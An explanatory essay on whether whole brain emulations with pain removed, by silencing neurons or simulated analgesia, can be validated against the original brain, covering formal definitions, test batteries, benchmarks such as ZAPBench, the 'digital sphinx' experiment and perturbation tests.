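# Can a brain emulation without pain be validated against the original brain?

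## Brain emulation and the proposal to remove pain

A whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces a particular brain's internal causal workings, not just its outward behaviour. The original is the animal or person whose brain is copied. Researchers hope that emulated animals could replace live ones in some medical and scientific experiments, and some hope that emulated people could outlive their bodies. But a model that copies a brain closely enough might also copy its capacity to suffer, which has led to the proposal that emulations should run without pain.

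In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Anders Sandberg described a basic procedure in which researchers scan the structure of one brain in detail, build a software model of its physiology from the scan, and run the model on suitable hardware. Much of the work is in turning the scan into a model. *Whole Brain Emulation*, the 2008 roadmap that Sandberg and Nick Bostrom wrote for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, has separate entries for filling gaps in the image data, tracing cells, finding synapses (the junctions through which neurons signal to one another), identifying cell types and estimating the model's numerical parameters. The finished model also needs a simulated body and surroundings, as Sandberg stressed in a talk covered by Gizmodo, because a brain takes its input from the senses and much of its output controls movement.

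Sandberg's definition of brain emulation, quoted in Chomanski's *Sims and Vulnerability* (2022), requires a model "so faithful to the original" that its internal causal structure is essentially the same. The model need not copy every molecule. The hope is that reproducing the structure at some level of abstraction will be enough, though nobody yet knows which level.

Emulations are the minority of simulations that aim to reproduce a system's internal workings as well as its behaviour. A programmer could make a virtual mouse squeal whenever a user pinches its tail by writing a single line of code that links the pinch to the squeal. The behaviour would be right, but nothing in the program would correspond to a mouse's nervous system. In an emulated mouse, the pinch would excite modelled sensory neurons, their activity would spread through a modelled spinal cord and brain, and those circuits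 would determine whether the mouse squealed. Such a model is attractive because it might also behave correctly in situations that nobody recorded when building it. The worry is that the model may also contain whatever makes a pinch hurt in a real mouse.

### The state of the work in late 2026

Work on whole nervous systems has so far concentrated on very small animals. The OpenWorm project models a roundworm with 302 neurons. The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* compares that number with the far larger network of Eon Systems, a company that announced an embodied fly in March 2026. Andregg (2026), in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, claimed 91% behavioural accuracy for it. Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a brain model of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synaptic connections, built on a published connectome,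 or wiring diagram, of the adult fly. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, slowly leaks charge, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. Virtual taste and dust activate the matching sensory neurons, and the resulting activity in a few output neurons steers a simulated body with 87 joints. Brain and body exchange signals every 15 milliseconds. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae, and eats.

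Eon acknowledges many limitations. The team chose many of the mappings between brain and body by hand, the walking comes from controllers trained to imitate real flies, and learning, hormones and internal states such as hunger are largely missing. In The Transmitter's *Digital sphinx raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga objected that a random network connected to the same body in this way might also produce a walking fly. Philip Shiu, Eon's head of engineering, conceded that the model is not a full copy of a fly. *Nature* has since published a map of the fly's entire nervous system (8 June 2026), which, according to The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new 'embodied' connectome reveals*, traces the links between the central nervous system and the body that earlier maps omitted. No group has a validated emulation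 of any mammal. Saad (2025) calls progress towards fine-grained emulation of the human brain modest and thinks such an emulation may take decades. One researcher told MIT's McGovern Institute that the field has no consensus on what a "good enough" emulation would be.

### Pain, nociception and pain affect

The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience of the kind that accompanies actual or potential tissue damage. Nociception is the detection and transmission of signals of actual or threatened tissue damage. It begins in specialised sensory neurons called nociceptors and can occur without pain. For example, a surgeon's incision still sets off nociceptive signals in an unconscious patient. Guidance on laboratory animals from the US National Academies also separates the reflexes that accompany nociception from the behaviour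 of an animal in distress. Because an animal may withdraw its paw by reflex, the movement is weaker evidence of pain than it appears.

Pain also has two parts, the sensing of its location and intensity and its unpleasantness, called pain affect. People can usually say where a pain is and how strong it is, and they can also say how much they mind it. The brain handles the two parts to some extent in different regions. NeuroBriefs (2026), a blog on neuroscience papers, associates the somatosensory cortex with location and intensity and the anterior cingulate cortex with unpleasantness, but warns that the division is imperfect. Hopkin's *Targeting Certain Brain Cells Can Switch Off Pain* reports supporting evidence from mice. When researchers turned off one set of neurons, the animals still sensed painful stimuli but no longer showed the associated discomfort.

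Researchers can check whether nociception occurs in an emulation by examining its modelled nociceptors and the pathways they feed. (The account of Eon's fly describes inputs for taste, smell, touch and vision but no nociceptors, so the question does not yet arise there.) Researchers cannot determine whether an emulation feels pain by inspecting its code unless they also have a theory of which physical or computational processes are felt.

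### Sandberg's precautionary proposal

Sandberg, a philosopher with a background in computational neuroscience, does not claim to have such a theory. Whether an emulation could feel anything depends in part on whether functionalism is true, the view that what makes something a mind is what its parts do, not what they are made of. Chomanski cites a critic of this view, Eric Mandelbaum, who argues that consciousness may depend on the brain's particular electrical and chemical machinery. If so, a model of the network of neurons alone might feel nothing. Sandberg does not expect agreement or an easy proof, so in Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* he recommends a "better safe than sorry" strategy.

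Sandberg's paper proposes a principle of analogy. In the version that BioEdge quotes, researchers should assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it correspondingly. If pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, so is pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse. The principle favors caution because treating unfeeling software gently only wastes some effort, while a laboratory that hurts a feeling emulation harms it as it would have harmed the animal, and can repeat the experiment on any number of copies. The principle would change little in practice for worms and insects, because laboratory rules place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates, but it would matter for mammals.

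Evidence can override the assumption. According to Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, the paper proposes that emulations get the treatment due to the corresponding animal "absent countervailing evidence". Asked what such evidence would look like, Sandberg described a model whose internal electrical activity does not resemble the real animal's, which would suggest that the simulation is not close at all. Activity resembling an epileptic seizure might also indicate that consciousness is absent, but he found this case more worrying because a model that can have something like a seizure is already closer to a brain. The precaution therefore applies most strongly to the most accurate emulations, which are the ones researchers would most like to have.

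Laboratories already use anaesthetics and analgesics to reduce the pain of live animals, so by analogy emulated animals should have pain relief too. Sandberg told Live Science that this might mean giving emulations virtual painkillers or leaving pain systems out of the simulation. He expects pain relief in software to be much better than drugs, because a programmer can omit the signals that correspond to pain, whereas a drug travels through the whole body and may not act mainly where it is needed.

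Sandberg does not suggest that removing pain would prevent all suffering in an emulation. His other concerns include monotonous virtual environments and emulations damaged by faulty scans. An emulation without pain could also still feel fear, hunger and distress at confinement. A pain-free emulation is therefore one from which researchers have removed pain, but not necessarily all suffering.

### Two ways of removing pain

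Sandberg's phrase "virtual painkillers" covers two different operations. The first, silencing, removes pain by deleting chosen neurons or connections in the emulation, or by holding them inactive. In a model like Eon's, this would take little programming, because a neuron can be silenced by setting the strength of all its outgoing connections to zero. Choosing which neurons to silence is harder. Silencing the nociceptors would stop the damage signals at their source, so an emulated mouse would not register a burn in any way. Silencing neurons that contribute to pain affect, like those in the mouse experiments, might leave the animal able to detect and locate the burn without minding it. Doing this requires knowing which neurons make pain unpleasant and whether they do anything else.

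Simulated analgesia removes pain by modelling what a painkilling drug does to receptors and neurons. The programmer specifies how the drug changes the cells that respond to it, applies the change wherever the relevant receptors occur, and lets the network run, without picking out the pain circuits. Real painkillers act in many places. A review summarised by MIT Brain and Cognitive Sciences covers six classes of drug that act against nociception in distinct ways, from opioids and ketamine to lidocaine and anti-inflammatories such as ibuprofen. Ketamine, for example, acts on glutamate receptors in peripheral neurons that connect to the spinal cord and in the cortex, where it also lowers arousal. According to Nautilus, opioids affect the brain, the spinal cord and the nervous system of the gut as well as the nociceptors. A faithful simulation of either drug would have to reproduce these other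 effects along with the pain relief.

Simulated analgesia is the more demanding method because it needs the distribution of receptors across the brain and a model of how each affected cell responds, while silencing needs a wiring diagram and a list of targets. The simplified neurons of the present fly model leave out most of the chemistry a simulated drug would need. The advantage of simulated analgesia is that it has a real counterpart, since the same drug can be given to patients and laboratory animals. Simulating a highly selective drug would differ little from silencing the cells it targets. Nautilus describes compounds of this kind, which shut down active nociceptors in mice while leaving other neurons untouched.

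*Towards AI Welfare Science and Policies* (2018), by Soenke Ziesche and Roman Yampolskiy, argues that because few if any sentient digital minds exist yet, the task is mostly to prevent suffering when people create them, not to re-engineer them afterwards. For emulations, this favours removing pain before the first run. If the method works, the emulation never feels pain, even briefly. However, researchers never observe the complete model running. They have only a scan of the intact brain and a running copy of an altered one. Even after the removal, an adult brain's connections still carry the effects of whatever pain the animal felt before the scan.

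The alternative is to keep the pain circuits in the model and have the software hold them inactive, or apply a simulated drug whose dose can later fall to zero. Researchers could then run the same emulation with and without pain and compare the results. But the emulation could still feel pain if the suppression failed or someone turned it off. Sandberg himself, quoted by Chomanski, warned that anybody with access to the system could erase or change an emulation's mental states. The same ability to edit emulations makes painless emulation conceivable, and it has other risks. Carl Shulman, quoted in Sloat's *Brain Emulations Pose Three Massive Moral Questions and a Scarily Practical One*, expected that people could alter emulation software to mimic drugs or neurosurgery, and that most experiments of this kind would leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill.

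Removing pain by any method conflicts with the purpose of building an emulation. Researchers can rely on an emulated mouse in place of a live one only if they have validated it, which means testing whether the model represents the real system well enough for its purpose. Sandberg defines an emulation as having essentially the same causal structure as the original, but his safeguard removes part of that structure. The loss would be easy to allow for if pain only made a mouse squeal, but if pain also shapes what the mouse attends to, learns, decides and does with its body, a pain-free emulation will differ from the original in many places. Researchers may then be unable to tell which differences come from the missing pain and which from errors in the model. They could find out by running the emulation with its pain intact, but they would risk causing the suffering that the safeguard is meant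 to prevent.

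## What it means to validate an emulation

The claim that an emulation shares its original's causal structure is useful only if someone can test it. Sandberg and Bostrom formalized the claim in a footnote to their 2008 roadmap, where they distinguished copying a brain's outputs from copying the process that produces them. Later writers on testing have largely kept this distinction.

### The formal definition

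The footnote treats a brain as a system whose state changes in steps. The state at time t is x(t), a list of every quantity that affects what happens next, such as the voltage of each neuron and the strength of each synapse. The system also receives an input I, which for a brain comes from the senses. A rule f takes the present state and the input and gives the next state:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))

A second rule, g, reads the output off the state:

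O(t) = g(x(t))

For a mouse, O(t) would be the commands that its brain sends to its muscles. The model has its own state X(t), update rule F and output rule G. It is a simulation if it starts from nearly the same state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs within some tolerance. It is an emulation if F also equals f up to a one-to-one relabelling of the states.

The allowance for relabelling is there because a model may write things down differently. It might store voltages in volts where a physiologist uses millivolts, so that every number is a thousand times smaller while the dynamics stay the same. More generally, let φ be a dictionary that translates each state of the original into a state of the model. The two sets of dynamics are the same if, for every state and input,

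F(I, φ(x)) = φ(f(I, x))

Translating a brain state into a model state and then advancing the model one step gives the same result as advancing the brain one step and then translating. The dictionary used for translation has to be one-to-one, so that two different brain states never become the same model state.

Sandberg and Bostrom add that the similar outputs must not be due to the form of G, the output rule. A program whose state is only a clock could have a G that contains a recording of everything a mouse did in one hour. Given that hour's inputs, the program would match the mouse perfectly, but only because of the recording, and it would fail at the first new input.

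The footnote's formal condition for a simulation is stricter than its wording. It requires |x(t) − X(t)| < ε₁, which limits the distance between the states and not just between the outputs, and it allows a small error ε₂ at the start. Later authors have followed the wording and require a simulation only to match outputs. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory from the copied brain or report that there was none. Max Schons, who led the project, told the Allen Institute that language models are in a sense brain simulators.

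In these terms, silencing changes f, and relabelling the states will not generally undo that change. A pain-free emulation made this way therefore fails the strict definition by construction.

### Chaos, noise and a softer standard

No emulation of a brain is likely to meet the strict definition anyway. In a chaotic system, small differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Suppose an error doubles every 10 milliseconds. In a tenth of a second it doubles ten times and becomes 1,024 times larger, so a scan a thousand times more precise would delay the divergence by only about a tenth of a second. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, and that stimulating a single neuron can influence an animal's decision about what it senses.

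Validation is still possible because brains are noisy too. A mouse that hears the same sound twice does not produce the same spikes twice, yet it remains the same mouse and behaves in much the same way. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. The emulation would then follow a path that the original might have taken, though not the one it did take. Zanichelli and colleagues describe the benchmark as a noise floor, the variability that researchers see when they repeat a trial in the same biological system.

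Researchers have to compare ranges of behaviour and activity, which takes many recordings of the original brain under the same conditions. They have to make those recordings before the scan, because the methods that map every synapse require a dead, sliced brain. If the emulation later does something odd, they can't test the original mouse again.

The softer standard also requires deciding which quantities should match. Bossard, Bekri and Destexhe (2026) argue in *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* that for many questions, reproducing each sequence of spikes is neither possible nor the relevant test. A model may reproduce the average activity and variability of a population of neurons without matching any individual trajectory, or get those population measures wrong despite following individual neurons closely.

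The formal definition also leaves open what belongs in x. In an informal poll at a 2007 workshop in Oxford, experts favoured levels of detail ranging from networks of spiking neurons to models that include the concentrations of neurotransmitters and other chemicals. Simulated analgesia would probably need the more detailed end of that range.

### Levels of success

Sandberg and Bostrom also sort possible achievements into six levels. The first two are inventories: a parts list, a complete scan, and a database that combines them. The sixth covers an emulation that can fill a particular person's social role, has conscious experiences of the same kind as the original's, or is the same person. They mostly set this level aside as poorly understood and hard to test, which leaves levels 3 to 5 as the ones that a laboratory could hope to check. (The roadmap also proposes an order in which to reach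 its milestones, which matters for testing in stages.)

At level 3, a functional brain emulation produces a substantial range of the basic activity typical of its species, such as slow-wave sleep or wakefulness. Researchers could check this by comparing the model's electrical rhythms with those of any healthy animal of that species. This is a low bar, because a model of a mouse brain might switch realistically between sleep and waking but still be unable to find food.

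Level 4 requires the full range of behaviour typical of the species and its full capacity to learn. For a mouse, that includes nesting, fleeing and fighting, as well as licking a wound and avoiding the place where it was hurt. A pain-free emulation would fall short of level 4 unless something other than pain made it lick wounds and avoid such places. Sandberg and Bostrom expected a simulated body to signal pain when it met excessive force or heat, but thought that pain from simulated inflammation might be "unnecessary verisimilitude".

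An emulation reaches level 5 when its activity resembles the original brain's more than any other brain's. It should keep most of the original's memories and skills, and somebody who knew the animal should be able to recognise it. To test the resemblance, researchers would need to record the original and other animals in the same situations and then see which one the emulation most resembled. Passing would not by itself show that the copy was good, because a poor copy of a mouse can still resemble that mouse more than it resembles the mouse's cage-mates.

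The test also depends on how much individuals differ. Zanichelli and colleagues report that as many as 40 to 50% of synaptic connections can vary between worms of the same age and sex, and it is unclear how much this matters for a simulation. Most existing evidence is about the species rather than the individual. For example, researchers modeled the circuits that control eye position in larval zebrafish using the wiring of a single fish, then checked the model against recordings from 20 fish. The model correctly predicted how sensitivity to eye position varies within each population of neurons. This is good evidence that the model fits zebrafish in general, but it provides little evidence about the individual whose brain supplied the wiring.

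### Verification and validation

An emulation can fail to match the animal because the software computes the model's equations inaccurately. Checking for this is called verification, while validation tests the model against the real system. Authors use these terms differently. Zanichelli and colleagues discuss validation under the heading "Verification", while Bossard and colleagues distinguish "simulator faithfulness" from "empirical adequacy".

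Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity“ Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, discuss a typical verification problem, the size of the time step. A digital computer advances a model in discrete time steps. If the steps are too long, the model's neurons start to fire in sync even though nothing in the equations causes them to. This false synchrony fades as the steps get shorter, so a programmer can detect it by running the same model again with a smaller step. Similarly, a programmer can check the effect of storing numbers less precisely by rerunning the model with more precise ones. Both checks compare runs of the model with each other, so they don't require data from a mouse.

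Modellers can also make mistakes when they derive simple equations from complicated ones. Bossard and colleagues found one in a family of models that replace thousands of neurons with a few averages. The original derivation had left out a term as large as some of those it kept, and two later models had reused the result. The correction changes the predicted size and stability of the fluctuations. Bossard and colleagues tested it against exact solutions of the fuller equations, again without any measurement from a brain.

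The step from scan to model needs its own check, but there is no known right answer to compare the model with. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, notes that neuroscience has no standardised reference brain whose circuits researchers fully understand. It proposes building virtual tissue with known wiring and testing whether reconstruction software can recover that wiring. Sandberg and Bostrom suggested the same approach in 2008. They also suggested running one model at the highest possible resolution and removing detail until the results changed.

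A pain-free emulation could pass all of these checks. Its altered equations are no harder to compute than the originals, and removing pain does not change the software that reads the scan. Problems arise only when researchers compare the running model with the animal.

The right comparison between an emulation and the original brain depends on what the emulation is for. *From Structure to Self* (Koene, 2025) considers medical uses, from replacing part of a brain to replacing all of it. These would need to preserve the patient's sense of self as well as their abilities, and the choice of evidence for that depends on one's philosophy of mind. Koene also asks whether it is ethical to discard imperfect emulations while searching for a good one. If emulations can suffer, validation tests may harm them before any experiment begins.

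### Test batteries and the correspondence rule

Linssen and Koene define fidelity as how closely the characteristics of the emulation match those of the real person. No single number can measure this, so they propose giving the person and the emulation a large battery of tests and comparing the resulting profiles.

One part of the battery concerns the activity of the network. Average firing rates are the simplest measure, but they miss a lot. Suppose that two neurons each fire ten times a second, one at even intervals of 100 milliseconds and the other in a quick burst followed by silence. Their rates are identical, and only the distribution of intervals between spikes separates them. Correlations show whether neurons fire together. Researchers divide time into short bins, count the spikes of neurons i and j in each bin, and compute

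r = cov(nᵢ, nⱼ) / (σᵢσⱼ)

where nᵢ and nⱼ are the counts, cov is their covariance and σᵢ and σⱼ are their standard deviations. A value near 1 means that the counts rise and fall together, and a value near 0 means that they have no linear relation. Doing this for every pair gives a matrix, and its main patterns of variation reveal groups of neurons that act in concert. Further tests look for sequences of spikes that repeat, for synchrony, and for the network's response to stimuli. Linssen and Koene concede that such results can be hard to interpret, because nobody can yet decode in general what spikes mean. A wrong correlation shows that something is off without showing what the emulation will do wrong as a result.

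The other part of the battery covers thought and behaviour, mostly with tests that psychologists already use on people. In the N-back task, which measures working memory, the subject watches a series of letters and responds when the current one matches the letter N places earlier. In the Stroop test, the subject sees the word "red" in green ink and has to name the colour of the ink. Other tests cover planning, language, mental rotation and social understanding, and motor tests range from placing pegs in a board to playing an instrument. Personal questions can test for memories that only the original would have. Very few of these tests would work on a mouse, so researchers would have to rely on mazes, dexterity tests and learning tasks.

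Under Linssen and Koene's rule, test scores measure how closely an emulation corresponds to the original. If the original was dyslexic, the emulation should be dyslexic as well, and an emulation that reads fluently has failed the test. An improvement counts against the emulation as much as a decline of the same size. This makes the rule awkward for pain relief, because someone whose back pain disturbs their concentration might do better on the N-back task once the pain was gone, and the improvement would be scored as a loss of fidelity.

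None of these tests has an agreed pass mark. Any pass mark must depend partly on the test's reliability, since people score differently on different days. A difference between emulation and original means little if it is smaller than the difference between two sittings by the same person. Uploading may itself also change someone's needs, goals and personality. Linssen and Koene say this would confound the comparison, and see it as a reason to test immediately after the upload, before the new circumstances have had much time to affect the emulation. They regard even a comprehensive battery of tests as necessary but not sufficient for judging fidelity.

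### Measuring the models that exist

Linssen and Koene assume a finished human emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues consider present models of worms, flies and fish, and first ask whether a model has the features it needs to be an emulation. Some of their scales describe outputs, such as the complexity of behaviour and how long the model can go on learning. Others describe the model's internals, such as the accuracy of the wiring, the range of cell types, and chemical signalling between neurons. A model that meets a set minimum on these scales is a "minimal brain emulation", and it needs at least 90% of the animal's neurons to count as a whole brain. They treat faithfulness as a separate measure of how well the model's predictions match a biological reference, so a model could meet the minimum and still be a bad copy.

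The State of Brain Emulation 2025 project rated existing simulations from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions. None did well on all ten, and some features were missing from every model. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025), a short summary of the project, reports strong modelling of connectivity but limited behavioural validation in the ratings of 12 landmark simulations.

ZAPBench, one of the field's most advanced benchmarks, scores predictions of brain activity, not behaviour. Researchers held a single larval zebrafish by the head while it responded to moving patterns, flashes and other visual displays. For about two hours, they recorded more than 70,000 neurons roughly once a second, using a protein that glows when calcium enters an active cell. A model receives 10 seconds of this activity and must predict the next 30. Its score is the average absolute difference between the predicted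 and recorded activity of each neuron.

The benchmark makes models comparable, which the field needs, but a good score does not show that a model is an emulation. One of the models tested on these data learns directly from the video of the glowing brain and contains no simulated neurons, wiring or body. It would be a simulation rather than an emulation under Sandberg and Bostrom's definition, however well it predicted the recording. The recording is also about a hundred times too slow to follow the fastest neurons in the fish.

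BAAIWorm, a 2024 model of 136 worm neurons in a simulated body, was tested at several levels. Its builders compared five of its neurons with electrical recordings from real ones, the correlations in its network's activity with imaging of the worm's brain, and its zigzag path towards food with the animal's. Together, these comparisons are stronger evidence than any one alone. But the builders had tuned the synapses to reproduce observed activity, so agreement at the network level partly measures how well the tuning worked.

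The neuroscientist Anthony Zador and colleagues have proposed relying on behaviour instead. A virtual animal passes their embodied Turing test if nobody can distinguish its behaviour from the real animal's, however much the two differ internally. An artificial beaver, for example, might have to build a dam. The proposal avoids the problem of deciding which internal details matter, but an experiment from 2026 shows that such a test can go badly wrong when the behaviour is simple.

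### The digital sphinx

About two weeks after Eon Systems announced its embodied fly, *The digital sphinx* (Brunton and colleagues, 2026) described a simulated fly with the nervous system of a worm. The nervous system was modeled on the connectome of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. The number of synapses set the strength of each connection, and the transmitter a neuron releases determined whether its connections were excitatory or inhibitory. The body was a physics simulation of a fruit fly, with 42 actuators to move its six legs and 148 sensors for the angles of its legs and body and how fast those angles were changing.

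The team joined the two in a deliberately meaningless way. They fed the fly's sensor readings into the worm's 82 sensory neurons through random connections, regardless of whether a neuron normally detects touch or chemicals. They placed an artificial neural network between the worm's motor neurons and the fly's legs and trained it by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a program through trial and error to earn a higher score. The score depended on how closely the legs followed recordings of real walking flies. Training did not change the worm's own connections.

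The sphinx walked, and its joint angles and leg coordination were highly realistic. Yet worms have no legs and move by bending their bodies, and a fly uses more motor neurons for its legs alone than a worm has neurons. The team concluded that they had learned nothing about either animal from the model. They argued that the worm's connectome only supplied activity rich enough for the trained network to turn into steps.

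Sandberg and Bostrom's remark about G excludes this case. The sphinx's update rule comes from the wrong species, but its outputs look right because training fitted the output rule to the target outputs. An observer who saw only the walking could not tell that the update rule was wrong.

The paper's reviewers pointed out limits to the experiment. The team suggested that a randomly connected network would have done equally well but did not test one, and a reviewer asked for that comparison or one with the worm's connections shuffled. Another reviewer doubted that the model was entirely meaningless. Fly walking depends on circuits that generate a rhythm, and worms have such circuits too, so the trained network might have been converting one rhythm into another. If so, the result could be much harder to repeat with a task such as visual navigation. The same reviewer asked how the team could have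 found out that the model was wrong if they had not known it from the start.

The sphinx shows only that matching behaviour is weak evidence about the brain when a trainable component connects brain to body and many different networks could drive the task. Both conditions hold for the walking of Eon's fly. Turaga's objection that a random network might walk as well suggests testing one for comparison. Benjamin Cowley, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told The Transmitter that this is an important control for models of this kind. If the random network walks too, the walking is no evidence that the wiring is right.

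### Perturbation tests

A better way to answer the reviewer's question is to perturb the model and the animal in the same way and compare their responses. Zanichelli and colleagues argue that any serious evaluation should include such perturbation tests alongside predictions of activity and tests of behaviour, because many different models often fit recordings of undisturbed activity equally well.

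Suppose a neuron's output is w₁a + w₂b, where a and b are the signals from two other neurons and w₁ and w₂ are the strengths of the connections. If a and b are always equal, the output is (w₁ + w₂)a. A model with strengths of 1 and 3 then behaves the same as one with strengths of 2 and 2, and more recording can't tell them apart. Silencing the first neuron can, because the output falls to 3b in one model and 2b in the other. The ambiguity is far worse in a real brain, where thousands of neurons share inputs and feed back on one another.

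Researchers usually do this with optogenetics, making chosen neurons sensitive to light and then switching them on or off with a laser. In the worm, one group activated neurons one after another while imaging the rest, and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The results often differed from what the wiring diagram predicted, partly because neurons also communicate by releasing chemicals outside their synapses. A model built only from a perfect wiring diagram would have got those cases wrong, even though its simulated worm might still have crawled convincingly.

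The sphinx could not be tested this way, because none of its neurons corresponds to a neuron in a fly. The obstacle to testing a genuine candidate is the amount of work, since every perturbation of the model needs a matching experiment on living animals. One proposal to measure the inputs and outputs of every neuron in the worm assumes thousands of hours of experiments.

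## The argument that removing pain defeats validation

Nobody appears to have published the full argument that researchers cannot check a pain-free emulation against its original. Its parts are in print, but in separate places. Sandberg recommends removing pain on ethical grounds, while Zanichelli and colleagues, who explain how to test a model against an animal, deliberately leave ethics out. The following version is a reconstruction from such parts:

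1. Validating an emulation means comparing its behaviour and internal activity with those of the original.
2. Pain systems influence much of what researchers compare.
3. Removing those systems therefore changes the emulation's behaviour and physiology in the tests.
4. Researchers cannot tell these changes from the effects of errors in the model.
5. Therefore, researchers cannot validate a pain-free emulation.

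### What the first three premises need

Premise 1 fits Linssen and Koene's correspondence rule, and *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a proposed simulated animal that researchers would judge by comparing it with real ones. But how strict the premise is depends on the standard for validation. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* takes Sandberg and Bostrom's footnote to cover the body as well as the brain, at all future times. By that standard, a pain-free mouse could fail because of its response to a single bite on the tail. If a model instead has to suit its purpose, it can pass for many purposes even if it responds wrongly to bites. No experiment can show which standard is right, so researchers have to choose one, along with the tests and tolerances, before they see the results.

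Premise 2 needs evidence that pain, or what an animal learned from earlier pain, affects how it performs on ordinary tests, such as running a maze or remembering where food is. Evidence that injured animals behave differently from healthy ones is not enough, because most of the tests in a battery involve no injury. Research on attention, learning, decisions and movement is relevant.

Premise 3 needs experiments that remove pain, since a brain might compensate for the loss. The result may also depend on which part of the pain system is removed. *Affective Valence as the Interoceptive Rate of Change of Jacobian Scale* (2026) illustrates this with a toy model of a body that has several patches of tissue, receptors that detect damage, and a gain that lets the receptors' signals change activity throughout the system. Without the receptors, the body loses more tissue because it no longer withdraws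 in response to damage. Without the gain, the receptors still fire and drive withdrawal, but their signals no longer have the system-wide effect that represents pain's unpleasantness. The paper likens the first case to congenital insensitivity to pain and the second to pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but do not mind it.

In the model, withdrawal continues without the gain because the receptors drive it directly. The result depends on that wiring, and researchers would have to find out whether a mouse has it. Still, premise 3 could be true of an emulation without nociceptors but false, at least for withdrawal, of one that lacks only pain affect.

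### The confounding problem

Premise 4 covers two problems. In the confounding problem, the emulation differs from the original, and researchers cannot tell whether the pain removal or a modelling error caused the difference. In the coverage problem, the emulation contains an error that the tests miss because they never run the functions that contain it.

Zanichelli and colleagues treat a mismatch between the model and the animal as a sign of a gap in the model, such as missing structural detail, too little functional data or a poor modelling choice. This is sensible when researchers have tried to make the model as accurate as possible. But if they have removed something on purpose, the removal could also cause the mismatch.

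Here is an example with invented numbers. A mouse stands in a box with two halves. A tone sounds, and a few seconds later the floor delivers a shock unless the mouse has crossed to the other half. After ten training sessions, the original mouse avoids the shock on 80% of trials. Researchers then scan its brain and train the pain-free emulation for ten sessions in a new box with a new tone, so that it cannot rely on memories of the original training. The emulation avoids the shock on 52% of trials.

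Suppose that each session closes a fraction α of the gap between the mouse's present avoidance rate and a ceiling c. Starting from zero, the rate after n sessions is

P(n) = c[1 − (1 − α)ⁿ]

The ceiling c depends partly on how much the mouse minds the shock, and α is its speed of learning. For the original, c is 80% and α is 0.4, which brings it almost to the ceiling in ten sessions. At least two quite different emulations would score 52%:

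- **A faithful model with pain blocked.** It learns as fast as the original, but c has fallen to 52% because the shock no longer hurts. (The rate stays above zero because the jolt still startles the mouse, and because it sometimes wanders across by chance.) The original would have done the same without pain.
- **A model with defective learning.** The jolt is startling enough that losing the pain makes no difference, so c is still 80%. But α is only 0.1, a quarter of the correct value, and 80% × (1 − 0.9¹⁰) is about 52%.

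An emulation could have a fault of the second kind if it leaves out parts of the original brain. Linssen and Koene report that manual proofreading of a fruit fly larva's reconstructed brain suggested that synapses were missing, and they warn that such omissions could erase or distort memories. Simpler models also leave out chemical processes inside neurons that learning depends on.

Mixtures of the two causes are possible as well. Let D be the difference between the scores, R the effect of removing pain and E the effect of errors in the model. If the effects simply add,

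D = R + E

Here D is −28 percentage points. R might be −28 and E zero, or the other way round. R might also be −40 and E +12, in which case the emulation learns too well and this error offsets part of the effect of losing pain. Even a score of 80% would not show that E is zero, because R and E could cancel.

Removing pain also makes bugs easier to miss in practice. Sandberg and Bostrom wrote in 2008 that neuroscience was still at an early "debugging" stage, in which researchers tested data and procedures mainly by replication or when something unexpected happened. Researchers would expect a pain-free emulation to behave oddly, so a team that sees a result of 52% can blame the missing pain and never look for a bug.

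Further testing can separate some of the possibilities. If training continues to 20 sessions, the faithful emulation stays at 52%, while the slow learner climbs to about 70%. Premise 4 is therefore false for this pair. It may still be true for other pairs, since an error that made the mouse forget part of each lesson could lower its maximum score and produce the same curve as blocked pain. Linssen and Koene suggest using surrogate models, which are versions with altered parameters, as a reference point. Researchers could run pain-free copies with deliberate faults in learning or memory and record the pattern of scores that each fault produces. They would then recognise those faults in other emulations, but would miss any they had not tried.

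### The coverage problem

García Alanis, Alizadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbational Validity for Foundation Models of Brain Dynamics*, give a mathematical reason why some errors stay hidden. They were concerned with models that predict how a brain will respond to interventions such as stimulation. In simplified form, their example is a system whose state x changes according to

dx/dt = h(x) + bu + noise

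where h(x) is what the system does on its own, u is an outside input, and b is how strongly the input acts. If u is always zero, the term bu is zero whatever the value of b. Two systems with different values of b then behave identically, and no amount of recording can distinguish them.

The same reasoning applies to pain if u stands for the signals from the nociceptors. Suppose b is 1 in a mouse and 3 in its emulation, so the emulation would react to an injury three times as strongly as the mouse. The emulation can pass every test as long as the software holds u at zero, and the error appears only when somebody turns the pain signals back on.

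Adding more painless tests may not help much. García Alanis and colleagues trained two identical neural networks on 60 simulated systems, each with two stable states. One network learned from undisturbed behaviour and the other from behaviour under varying inputs. Both were then adapted to 20 new systems using only a few measurements of each, and the network trained with inputs predicted their responses better. The inputs had also pushed the training systems into states they rarely visited on their own, so the team tested the two factors separately. Training on inputs alone gave errors 1.94 times lower than training on the rare states alone. By analogy, putting a pain-free mouse into many unusual situations is a poor substitute for testing its response to pain. The simulated systems were very simple and the team could observe their states directly, so the size of the effect may not carry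 over to brains.

The mathematics of the hidden gain applies to any function that depends entirely on pain signals. *Measuring Human Behavior Through Controlled Perturbations* (2026) defines validation as showing that a model responds like the real system to disturbances not used to fit it. If researchers exclude pain from both fitting and testing, a successful test validates the emulation only for painless situations.

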